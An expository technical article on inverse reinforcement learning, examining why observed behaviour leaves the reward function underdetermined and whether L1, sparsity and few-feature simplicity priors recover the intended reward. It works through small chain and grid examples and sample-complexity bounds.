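# Simplicity and sparsity priors over reward functions, and whether they favour the intended reward

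## Why behaviour does not settle the reward, and what a simplicity preference is asked to do

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, or to each move it can make, and the agent seeks a high total over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches the agent act and tries to infer its reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the aim as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which spares a designer from writing the reward function by hand.

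Many reward functions, usually infinitely many, explain the same behaviour equally well, so a method that infers a single reward from behaviour needs a rule for choosing among them. One common rule is to take the simplest. The intended reward is the one that the designer or demonstrator means to pursue, even in situations nobody has yet observed. Whether the simplest reward is also the intended one depends on what "simplest" means and on what the observer wants to use the inferred reward for.

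### A walk from A to B

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a minimal example in which an agent moves from place A to place B. The agent could be moving because it likes B or because it dislikes A, and its behaviour is consistent with both.

Researchers describe such a case as a Markov decision process. The places are states. In each state the agent has some actions, here to stay or to walk, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state for each action. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps later by 0.81. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest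 expected return. The IRL observer usually knows everything in this description except the reward.

Suppose the reward depends only on where each step ends, so that it is a pair of numbers, one for A and one for B. An agent that likes B has the reward (0, 1), and one that dislikes A has (−1, 0). Walking to B and staying there is optimal whenever B's number is at least as large as A's, and that inequality is all the observer learns. The rewards that satisfy it form the feasible set, which here is half of the plane. Larger problems have a list of inequalities, all linear in the reward, with one for each state and each action the agent passed over there. Amin and Singh (2016) restate this result from earlier work by Ng and Russell in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called the existence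 of many rewards that explain the same behaviour "degeneracy" and proposed a linear programme to pick one.

With only two places, the two accounts of the walk are equivalent, because their rewards differ by 1 at every step whatever the agent does. They are no longer equivalent if we add a third place, C, a dead end that the agent can reach from A and that pays 0 on both accounts. The rewards for A, B and C are then (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The walk to B is still optimal under both, though an agent that dislikes A would be equally happy at C. If the road to B is closed, the agent that dislikes A goes to C, while the agent that likes B has no reason to move.

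### What the observations leave open

The zero reward is in the feasible set because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. The same is true of any constant reward, and Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments, however long, excludes such rewards. Normalising does not help much. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but not the reward that spreads the total evenly over all states and actions. A linear-programming solver may return that uniform reward, depending on the objective and on how the solver breaks ties.

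The choice of units is a milder source of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change which policies an agent prefers. In Amin and Singh's setting, where reward depends only on the state and the agent acts for ever, adding a constant does not change them either, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same incentives in different units.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, call it a potential, and change the reward as follows:

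R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The extra terms do not change the ranking of policies. Along any path, the discounted terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that the policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, whatever the transition rule.

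In the example of walking from A to B, suppose the original reward is 1 for each step that ends at B and 0 otherwise. Setting Φ to 10 in both places subtracts 1 from every step (because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1), which gives the reward that is −1 for each step that ends at A and 0 otherwise. If we instead apply Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1 to the original reward, the new reward is 1.9 for walking from A to B, 0.9 for staying at B, −1 for going back to A and 0 for staying at A. The return from walking to B and staying there is still 10, even though these rewards look like a different set of motives.

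When episodes can end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be zero in terminal states. The walk shows why. If the episode ends on arrival at B with a reward of 1, and we add 1 to the reward for every step, including the last, walking straight to B earns 2 but staying at A forever earns 10. The supposedly harmless constant has changed the best behaviour from walking to B to staying at A.

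All rewards that differ only by potential shaping make up a shaping class. The class matters because of a converse that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, positive linear rescaling and potential shaping are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change may make the agent's optimal policy a bad one by the lights of the original reward. (For rewards that depend only on the state arrived at, the class shrinks to the constants, since any other potential would make the payment depend on where the step began.)

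The last source of ambiguity is the environment. Rewards from different shaping classes can produce the same behaviour in the one environment the observer watched. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The reward may be at x alone, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path allows it. The agent's behaviour in that maze fits both explanations. In a maze with different walls, the agent's route reveals the reward at y. In yet another, the agent prefers y once x is eleven or more steps away and y is four or fewer. With a discount factor of 0.8, that choice would mean that the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, of the reward at x.

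Two rewards can also differ in ways that average out when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either state has the same expected value as a reward of 100 in the first state and −98 in the second. If the probability of the first state rises to 0.9, the constant reward still averages 1, but the other averages 80.2. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any true reward, and any choice of expected values at the states and actions where the dynamics have changed, some reward has those expected values and is indistinguishable from the true reward under the original dynamics. The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state, and this particular ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the current state and action.

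How much remains open also depends on how the demonstrator makes mistakes. A perfectly optimal agent reveals only which actions are best. A noisily rational (or Boltzmann) agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that the frequency of a mistake tells the observer how much the mistake costs. In that case, Skalse and colleagues show, the full policy fixes the reward up to potential shaping and the kind of redistribution between next states just described. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this type to continuous states and actions, with one more exception for transitions that never occur. Shehab and colleagues use an explicit formula for the whole family: pick any function ν of state and time (zero at the end), and the reward

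r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ · (expected ν at the next state)

makes the observed policy π optimal for an agent that also values some randomness in its own choices. Each choice of ν gives another valid answer.

These results assume that the planner, the procedure that turns a reward into a policy, is known. If the planner is also unknown, even a reasonable simplicity prior cannot single out the true planner and reward, according to a result by Armstrong and Mindermann quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

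Better data can resolve some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an experimenter who can build any environment. She first makes the agent choose between pairs of states in which it could remain forever, and finds the best and the worst by elimination. She then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds by repeated halving to find the point of indifference. This recovers the reward up to units and a chosen error, and the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically in the number of states divided by that error. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly find that, for agents with noisy policies, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. A second discount factor can help because a shaping term built for γ = 0.9 no longer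 cancels at γ = 0.5.

A preference for simple rewards is a poor substitute for such data. Amin and Singh ran simulations on ten-by-ten mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They inferred the reward from a single maze using Ng and Russell's rule, which favours sparse rewards, and repeated this with many mazes and penalty weights. Even the best combination left an error above 5 on the worst square. The true reward was sparse, so the rule's preference suited it, but that did not make up for behaviour the agent had never had occasion to show.

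### Three standards of success

"Finding the intended reward" can mean at least three things, and claims about simplicity are hard to assess without knowing which one the claimant means.

The weakest requirement is that the learned reward produce the same behaviour in the same environment. A factory that wants a robot to repeat a demonstrated task on the same bench needs only a reward whose optimal policies on that bench are those of the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues give the general condition that data suffice for a use when any two rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same result in that use. Most kinds of data meet this condition for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Demonstrations meet it provided the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. This rules out the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences would then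 take every action some of the time.

A stronger standard requires the learned reward to produce the same behaviour as the intended reward when the dynamics change, such as when roads close, motors wear or the robot moves from a simulator to a kitchen. Jenner and Gleave call this kind of transfer a major motivation for learning a reward instead of copying the policy directly. It is guaranteed for every possible change in dynamics only if the learned reward lies in the intended reward's shaping class, up to a positive scale factor. Choosing the wrong reward within that class does not affect optimal behaviour, but choosing the wrong class can, as it did for the agent at A when the road to B closed.

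The strictest standard for recovering the intended reward is to recover exactly the same function, with the same values everywhere. Behaviour alone cannot meet this standard, but Amin and Singh argue that differences of unit do not matter. That seems right for an ideal optimiser, but the form of the reward matters a little more for real ones. Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a policy easier or harder to learn, so two rewards with the same optimal policy may produce different agents in practice. The form also matters to a person who has to read and check the reward.

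A simplicity preference therefore has two uses, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. The first is to pick a convenient representative from a shaping class, where a mistake makes the reward harder to read or training slower. Jenner and Gleave use simplicity only for this purpose. They start with a learned reward and search its class for a version that people can understand. The second use is to choose between classes, and that choice implies a claim about what the demonstrator wants.

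### A penalty is a prior

Simplicity is one of several criteria for choosing among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Some methods prefer the reward that makes the demonstrated policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin, and Kim and colleagues mention work by Lazzati and Metelli that chooses a central point of the feasible set. Shehab and colleagues observe that there is generally no consensus on how to choose. Unlike the other criteria, simplicity is easy to interpret as a belief about which rewards are more likely.

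Methods that prefer simple rewards typically minimise a misfit plus a penalty. Write D for the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R after the observations, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

−log P(R | D) = −log P(D | R) − log P(R) + constant

The first term on the right is the misfit, which is large when R makes the observed actions improbable. The second is the penalty, which is large when R is improbable under the prior. Minimising their sum gives the most probable reward. If the observer assumes perfect optimality and checks only whether D is consistent with R, the misfit is the same for every reward in the feasible set and infinite outside it, so the penalty alone determines which feasible reward is chosen.

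The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, under which each reward value r independently has density (1/2b) · exp(−|r|/b). The negative logarithm of that density is |r|/b plus a constant, so λ = 1/b. The penalty weight therefore encodes an assumption about how large rewards usually are. With b = 1, a reward function of total magnitude 3 has a prior density e² (about 7.4) times lower than one of total magnitude 1. It has the higher posterior density only if it makes the observed behaviour more than 7.4 times as probable. Other penalties also correspond to priors. If the penalty is one bit for each bit of description, each extra bit halves the prior probability, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

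Unlike in much of statistics, a handicap like this often does not fade here as data accumulate. Two rewards in the same shaping class give the demonstrator's actions the same probability, so no number of demonstrations changes their relative probability. The same holds for rewards from different classes that agree in the observed environment. This second case is the dangerous one, because more observation in that environment will never correct a prior that favours the wrong reward.

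The L1 penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which gives zero probability to any reward being exactly zero. The penalty still produces sparse answers because the prior's density has a sharp peak at zero and the method returns the peak of the posterior. Someone who believes that most states carry no reward should use a prior that puts positive probability on a reward of exactly zero.

### Five meanings of "simple"

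A reward function can count as simple because its values are small, as measured by the L1 penalty. It can also count as simple because few states carry any reward, however large those rewards are. It may depend on few features, which are measurable properties of the state such as speed or distance from a wall. It may give reward only for reaching a single goal, in which case the observer only has to infer which goal on a list the agent is pursuing. Or it may have a short description. The ideal measure of this is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed language.

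Measures of simplicity and sparsity can disagree. Rewarding ten squares with 1 each gives a smaller total than rewarding one square with 20, even though it rewards more squares. On a ten-by-ten grid, a reward of 1 on every square of the left half covers fifty squares, but it depends on one feature and takes one line of code. A reward on three squares scattered at random is far sparser, but its description has to list three positions. When choosing their cost functions, Jenner and Gleave similarly note that a sparse reward is easy to understand, and so is a dense one that has one value in each of two regions.

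Simplicity priors can disagree even about an agent that walks from A to B, with C as a third place. Liking B, (0, 1, 0), and disliking A, (−1, 0, 0), tie on total size and on the number of states with nonzero reward. A prior over single goals doesn't include disliking A, so it assigns full confidence to liking B, even though the walk gives no evidence for one over the other. Adding 1 everywhere turns disliking A into (0, 1, 1), which gives the same incentives but has twice the size and count, so liking B now ranks as simpler. Before comparing two rewards for simplicity, a method therefore has to fix one form for each class of rewards with the same incentives, or search each class for its simplest member.

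## Small rewards and few rewarded states: the L1 penalty

Ng and Russell, who named the degeneracy problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, dealt with it by scoring every feasible reward on how clearly it separates the demonstrated policy from its alternatives and how small its values are, measured with an L1 penalty. Later accounts differ on the penalty's purpose. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a preference for smaller values. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the method for modern solvers and justify the penalty by the belief that a reward should be as sparse as possible, meaning zero in most states. Small and sparse are different properties, as a three-state example shows.

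### When a policy is optimal

Take a finite set of states, with a reward r(s) for each step the agent spends in state s. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy, so that row i lists the chances of each next state from state i. Let Pₐ be the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value V of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

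V = r + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …. Its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an agent that starts in state i and follows the policy.

By Bellman's optimality condition, a policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation improves on it. In each state, the agent must do no better by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does there, so only the values of the next states matter:

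(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a

These inequalities define the feasible set. For each state, the left-hand side is the policy's margin over action a. If every margin is strictly positive, the policy is the only optimal one, but if some are zero, the agent has other equally good choices.

A constant reward makes every margin zero, so adding a constant to any reward leaves all its margins alone.

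### The linear programme

Ng and Russell then pick a reward from the feasible set by solving the following problem:

maximise Σᵢ (smallest margin in state i) − λ Σᵢ |rᵢ|

subject to every margin ≥ 0 and every |rᵢ| ≤ Rmax

The smallest margin in a state is the margin over the next-best action. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the first term favours rewards that clearly distinguish the demonstrated policy from the others. Without the bound Rmax, the sum could grow indefinitely, because multiplying a reward by 10 also multiplies its margins by 10.

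The L1 norm is convenient because the penalty becomes linear once each rᵢ is written as a positive part minus a negative part. An ordinary linear-programming solver can then handle the whole problem. In the version by Zhu and colleagues, a problem with m states and k actions has 2mk inequalities, or 2,560 for a 16-by-16 grid with five actions. A penalty on squared rewards would tend to shrink values without making them exactly zero.

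Ng and Russell tested the programme on a five-by-five grid. According to Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation, the agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for an absorbing square in the upper-right corner, with a 30% chance that a move goes in a random direction. The Gradient reports that the estimated reward became simpler as λ increased, and Shaz-5 obtained a reward close to the true one. These results are encouraging but limited, because Ng and Russell put the reward on a single square, which is the case that suits a sparsity preference best.

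Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test on a 16-by-16 grid where the agent can also stay put and 10% of moves are random. They set λ to 2 and Rmax to 100. The solver took 1.65 seconds, and the optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the original in 94% of states. The constraints force the demonstrated policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the other 6% are presumably ties or numerical error. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85, where 1 would mean they were proportional. This figure is hard to interpret because adding a constant to a reward leaves the incentives unchanged but changes the cosine similarity, unless both rewards are first brought to a common range (as Zhu and colleagues do for their plots).

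### Choosing λ, and what fixes the scale

The margins and the penalty both scale with the reward, so doubling a reward doubles its score. Scaling up a reward therefore improves a positive score, while shrinking the reward towards zero improves a negative one. As a result, the programme returns either a reward that reaches the bound or, once λ passes a threshold, zero everywhere.

Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relays Ng and Russell's advice to set λ just below the threshold, which gives the "simplest" reward that is not zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a λ at which zero is certain to be a solution. In practice, they recommend finding the threshold by bisection, which means solving the problem at a middle value of λ, checking whether the resulting reward is zero everywhere, and halving the interval.

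The scaling argument also implies that, just below the threshold, the only rewards with a positive score are those with nearly the highest ratio of summed margin to L1 norm. Following the advice therefore means looking for the reward that produces the most separation per unit of reward. This criterion is well defined, but it isn't obviously related to what the demonstrator wanted.

The L1 penalty does not determine the scale of the recovered rewards, which double if Rmax is doubled. Zhu and colleagues point out that Rmax does not affect which rewards are non-zero, so the user can set it to any positive number.

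Rescaling rewards matters more when the observer allows for mistakes. A noisily rational demonstrator choosing between two actions, one worth 1 more than the other, picks the better one about 73% of the time. If all its rewards double, that rises to about 88%. An L1 penalty shrinks the estimated rewards below the values that best fit these frequencies, which makes the demonstrator look more erratic than it is.

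### A three-state chain

An agent moves among three states, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. Moving right takes it forward one state, or leaves it at 3 if it is already there. Moving left takes it back one state, or leaves it at 1 if it is already there. The discount factor is 0.5, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator always moves right.

An agent at 3 stays there and collects r₃ for ever, so V₃ = 2r₃. Working backwards, V₂ = r₂ + r₃ and V₁ = r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₃. The margins of right over left are:

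- State 1: V₂ − V₁ = −r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₃
- State 2: V₃ − V₁ = −r₁ − 0.5r₂ + 1.5r₃
- State 3: V₃ − V₂ = −r₂ + r₃

They add up to −2r₁ − r₂ + 3r₃, so the programme maximises

−2r₁ − r₂ + 3r₃ − λ(|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃|)

Each unit of punishment at state 1 adds 2 to the margins and λ to the penalty, so it improves the objective as long as λ is below 2. By the same reasoning, punishing state 2 helps when λ is below 1, and rewarding state 3 helps when λ is below 3. All the resulting rewards satisfy the three inequalities, so the constraints do not change these cut-offs.

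| λ | Reward returned | Summed margin | Same incentives on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) | 6 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | 5 | (0, 0.5, 1) |
| Between 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No preferences |

Ties occur at exactly 1, 2 and 3. Zhu and colleagues' formula puts the collapse at 3, the largest of the three coefficients, so Ng and Russell's advice selects the reward (0, 0, 1), a goal at state 3.

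As the last column of the table shows, the answer with three non-zero entries, (−1, −1, 1), gives the same incentives as the answer with one, (0, 0, 1), because it is (0, 0, 1) doubled with 1 subtracted from every entry. When λ is small, the programme uses both ends of the permitted range because that is the only way to fit in a difference of 2. The answer at intermediate λ is a different motive, since it places state 2 halfway between the other two. Raising λ therefore changes the inferred motive from a goal at 3 to a graded preference for moving right and then back to a goal at 3, rather than giving ever simpler versions of one explanation.

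The result also depends on the bounds placed on the rewards. Zhu and colleagues allow for a user who knows that rewards are non-negative, and their published code for tuning λ requires them to be. With that bound, rewards at states 1 and 2 of the chain could only reduce the summed margin. The programme would therefore return (0, 0, 1) for every λ below 3, including zero, so the penalty would not be what makes the answer sparse.

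### A demonstrator who was running away

Now suppose the demonstrator dislikes state 1 and is indifferent between states 2 and 3, so its reward is (−1, 0, 0). The margins of moving right are 1 in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3. Always moving right is optimal, though stepping back to state 2 from state 3 would be equally good.

The programme must still return the goal at 3, because its input is the same policy. Both rewards have one non-zero entry of size 1, so they tie on size and on count, and the penalty favours neither. The result comes from the first term, because the goal has a summed margin of 3 and the aversion has a summed margin of 2.

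This advantage does not depend on the choice of γ. For a general discount factor the margins sum to

2(1 + γ)r₃ − 2γr₂ − 2r₁

so a goal at 3 scores 2(1 + γ) and an aversion to 1 scores 2. With γ = 0.9 that is 3.8 against 2. The goal wins whenever the future counts at all, because an agent that settles at 3 collects the reward on every later step. Nothing about the demonstrator's behaviour supports the preference. It comes from the decision to reward separation, and it will tilt the answer towards goals for any demonstrator that ends up somewhere and stays.

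To see the cost, change the map. The agent starts at 2, where it can stay or walk to 1. From 1 it can stay or walk on to 3, where it remains. There is no other way to reach 3. Under the recovered reward (0, 0, 1), staying at 2 is worth 0, and walking through 1 to 3 is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the agent walks. Under the true reward (−1, 0, 0), staying is worth 0 and the walk is worth −0.5. An agent trained on the recovered reward marches straight through the one place the demonstrator wanted to avoid. (The reward returned for λ between 1 and 2 makes the agent exactly indifferent here.)

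The second discount factor that Cao and colleagues use for noisy demonstrators would not help here, because moving right is optimal under both rewards for every γ.

### Requiring every margin to be at least 1

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the sum of margins. They ask for the smallest reward that makes every margin at least 1:

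minimise Σᵢ |rᵢ|, subject to every margin ≥ 1

This removes λ and Rmax. Requiring every margin to be at least 1 fixes the scale of the reward, since any reward with strictly positive margins can be rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1. The requirement also excludes the zero reward and every other constant reward.

Komanduru and Honorio derive this problem geometrically. For each state and each alternative action, the margin is the dot product of the reward with a fixed vector F, the change in discounted visits to each state when the agent takes the demonstrated action instead of the alternative. If these vectors are treated as points in space, a reward defines a flat surface through the origin (a hyperplane), and the policy is optimal under that reward if all the points lie on one side of the surface or on it.

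They distinguish three regimes by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points:

- **The origin is inside the hull.** No surface through the origin has all the points on one side, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no non-zero reward explains the policy.
- **The origin is on the boundary.** Some non-zero reward explains the policy, but always with at least one tie.
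- **The origin is outside the hull.** Infinitely many rewards explain the policy, even after discounting changes of scale, and some make it strictly optimal.

Taken literally, the first regime is empty, because a constant reward gives zero margins in every problem and so some non-zero reward always explains the policy. Geometrically, the entries of each F sum to zero, so all the points lie in one hyperplane and their hull has no interior. The classification works once we set constant rewards aside and work within that hyperplane.

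An agent that could stay in A or B but moves back and forth between them forever is an example of the first regime. Leaving A is optimal only if B is at least as good, and leaving B is optimal only if A is at least as good, so the two rewards must be equal. If we add a state C that the agent leaves for A, the problem moves to the second regime, because the agent may prefer A and B to C but must still be indifferent between A and B. The three-state chain belongs to the third regime, because a goal at state 3 makes every margin positive.

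Behaviour of the first kind is common, since people and animals often pursue one goal after another. Zhu and colleagues studied a simulated snake that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. The reward moves each time the snake reaches it, so no single reward function fits the whole path of 2,022 actions. They assumed the observer knew the 48 moments when the reward moved, split the path at those moments, and required each piece to be optimal only on the states it visited. In every piece, the state with the largest estimated reward was the reward's true location, though in this test, too, only one state was rewarded at a time.

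Komanduru and Honorio restrict their method to the third regime. They call a problem β-strictly separable if some reward with L1 norm 1 makes every margin at least β. Finding the smallest reward with margins of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the reward of norm 1 with the largest minimum margin. Their programme therefore maximises the worst margin per unit of reward, whereas Ng and Russell's, near the threshold for λ, maximises the total margin per unit.

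On the chain the two give different answers. Add the first of the three requirements to half of the third:

(−r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.5r₃) + 0.5(−r₂ + r₃) = −r₁ + r₃ ≥ 1.5

No reward can satisfy this with an L1 norm below 1.5. The reward (−0.5, 0, 1) has a norm of exactly 1.5 and margins of 1, 2 and 1, so it is the solution. The reward (0, 0, 2) also meets the requirements, with margins of 1, 3 and 2, and it is sparser because only one state has a nonzero reward. But it is not the programme's solution because its norm is 2.

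The fleeing demonstrator fares worse here than before. Its true reward has a margin of 0 in state 3, and scaling cannot raise that to the required 1, so the true reward is excluded before the penalty is applied.

### Why the smallest total is not the fewest rewards

The L1 penalty favours two moderate rewards in different states over one large reward if the two satisfy the constraints with a smaller total magnitude. This happens on the chain. With a reward only at the goal, state 3, that reward must be 2 to give state 1 a margin of 1, because discounting weakens its effect. Adding a small punishment at state 1 allows a smaller goal reward and gives the same margin with a smaller total magnitude.

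The two measures also treat the free constant differently. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 2, 3) on five states have an L1 norm of 6 and three non-zero entries. Subtracting 1 from each leaves the incentives unchanged and gives (−1, −1, 0, 1, 2), which has an L1 norm of 5 but four non-zero entries. The L1 norm is smallest when the rewards are shifted so that their median is zero, and the count of non-zero entries is smallest when the most common reward is shifted to zero. When more than half of the states share one value, that value is both the median and the most common, so the same shift minimises both measures.

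Statisticians nonetheless use the L1 norm to find sparse answers because it is easy to minimise. Finding the answer with the fewest non-zero entries means trying combinations of states, which becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Results in sparse recovery give conditions under which the two problems have the same solution.

Its standard setting is a set of equations. Imagine that the observer knew every margin exactly. Two rewards with the same margins differ by some vector h whose own margins are all zero. Suppose the true reward is non-zero only on a set S of states. Adding h can lower the total on S by at most the sum of |hᵢ| over S, and it raises the total outside S by the sum of |hᵢ| there. So if

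sum of |hᵢ| inside S < sum of |hᵢ| outside S, for every such h other than zero

the true reward has the smallest L1 norm of all the rewards with those margins. If the inequality holds for every set of k states, minimising the L1 norm recovers every reward with at most k non-zero entries, and no other reward with the same margins is as sparse. This requirement is known as the null space property. In words, no change that the data fail to register may be concentrated on a few states.

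On the chain, the only vectors with zero margins are the constants. Each of the three states holds a third of a constant vector's total, which is less than half, so the property holds for k = 1. The observer would recover (0, 0, 2) from the exact margins 1, 3 and 2. From 1, 1 and 0, it would recover (−1, 0, 0) and learn that the demonstrator was avoiding the first state. The observer could get exact margins from a noisily rational demonstrator if it knew how noisy the demonstrator was.

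A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals only the signs of the margins. This gives the observer inequalities, but sparse recovery needs equations. Many rewards that differ by more than a constant satisfy these inequalities, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them the L1 norm will select. On the chain, the L1 norm selects a reward with two non-zero entries, even though one would be enough.

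Even in linear estimation, the theory behind the L1 penalty assumes that the true vector is sparse. *Statistical Linear Estimation with Penalized Estimators* (2012) explains that L1 penalties permit useful error bounds when there are at least as many unknowns as samples, provided that the true vector has many zeros. The penalty exploits sparsity where it exists, but provides no evidence that the true vector is sparse.

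### What the sample bound guarantees

In Komanduru and Honorio's method, the penalty also helps with estimation error, a purpose that has little to do with sparsity. In practice the observer estimates the transition probabilities from samples, so the vectors F contain errors. A reward may therefore make the policy optimal under the estimated probabilities but not under the true ones.

Suppose every entry of every F is off by at most ε. The error in a margin is then at most ε times the L1 norm of the reward, so a reward whose estimated margins are all at least 1 has true margins of at least 1 − ε × norm. On the chain, the true margins of (−0.5, 0, 1) are certain to stay nonnegative for ε up to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, but those of (0, 0, 2) only for ε up to 0.5. A smaller L1 norm guarantees tolerance of larger errors in F, and here the sparser reward has the larger norm and therefore the weaker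 guarantee.

Komanduru and Honorio complete the argument by showing that the norm of their solution is at most 1/(β − ε). The true margins are then non-negative whenever ε is at most β/2. It remains to ask how many samples bring the errors down that far. Their answer is that

m ≥ (64 / αβ²) × [((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ)

samples suffice, with probability at least 1 − δ, for the recovered reward to make the demonstrated policy optimal on the true map. Here n is the number of states, k the number of actions, and d the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action. Every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α.

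The paper summarises this as growth on the order of d² log(nk)/β². An earlier version had n² in place of d², so the published bound is better for maps where each action leads to only a few places. But the summary leaves out α. The one-step probabilities of reaching n states cannot add up to more than 1, so α is at most 1/n, and the number of samples grows at least in proportion to the number of states. The bound also becomes infinite as β approaches zero, which is where the second regime begins. There the policy is only tied for optimal, and the slightest error can break the tie.

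Komanduru and Honorio tested their method on randomly generated problems, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each. They set γ to 0.1 and checked that the problems were separable, with β about 0.0032. At that β, d²log(nk)/β² is roughly 8 million for the smaller problems and 19 million for the larger, before any constants. Their method's success rate reached 100% shortly after the number of samples the theorem requires. Ng and Russell's programme did much worse at both sizes. Three other methods, including Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior, also did much worse on the seven-state problems.

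The comparison says something useful about the L1 penalty. Ng and Russell's programme includes the same penalty, and the Laplace prior is its Bayesian counterpart, yet both did much worse. The likely source of the advantage is the demand that every margin be at least 1, because Ng and Russell allow margins of exactly zero, which a small error can turn negative. The test itself was narrow. With γ at 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for one hundredth of its value, so these problems involve hardly any planning. And a trial counted as a success if all the true margins were non-negative, a standard that the zero reward would pass every time. (The constraints of Komanduru and Honorio rule that answer out, so it does not explain their own results.)

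Both the theorem and the experiments concern the weakest of the three standards of success, producing the same behaviour in the same environment. The separating reward in the definition of β can be any reward that works, not necessarily the demonstrator's. For the demonstrator who flees state 1, the theorem's guarantee holds, since the method returns (−0.5, 0, 1), and always moving right is optimal on the chain under that reward. On the map where 3 lies beyond 1, staying at 2 is worth 0 under the same reward and walking to 3 is worth −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent again goes through state 1.

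Researchers who need only the behaviour can accept this. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, and say that it may never recover that reward. Researchers who need the reward for something else can estimate the whole feasible set and select a single reward later, as in a recent line of work that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe in *Offline Inverse RL*. On the chain, such an estimate would include both the goal at 3 and the aversion to 1, and someone who knows why the demonstrator was moving could then choose between them.

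## Rewards built from few features

Giving every square of a 128-by-128 grid its own reward takes 16,384 numbers. Most practical methods describe each state by a short list of features and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s and wᵢ is its weight. In this section a sparse reward is one with few non-zero weights, even if it pays something in every state. (The tabular L1 programme is the special case in which each state has a feature of its own.)

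A linear reward makes the return easy to compute. It is the weighted sum of the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent expects to accumulate. Abbeel and Ng rely on this for their guarantee. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return under every choice of weights, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert without knowing the weights. The number of demonstrations that suffices for this is

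m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ)

where ε is the tolerated loss and δ the probability of failure. The bound depends on the number of features d, and the number of states does not appear in it. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on the 128-by-128 grid, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. Each block carried a reward with probability 0.1. They ran it once with all 64 features and once with only the features that truly had non-zero weights. With δ at 0.05, going from 64 features to six cuts the sufficient number of demonstrations about fifteenfold, which is one practical reason to want a sparse reward.

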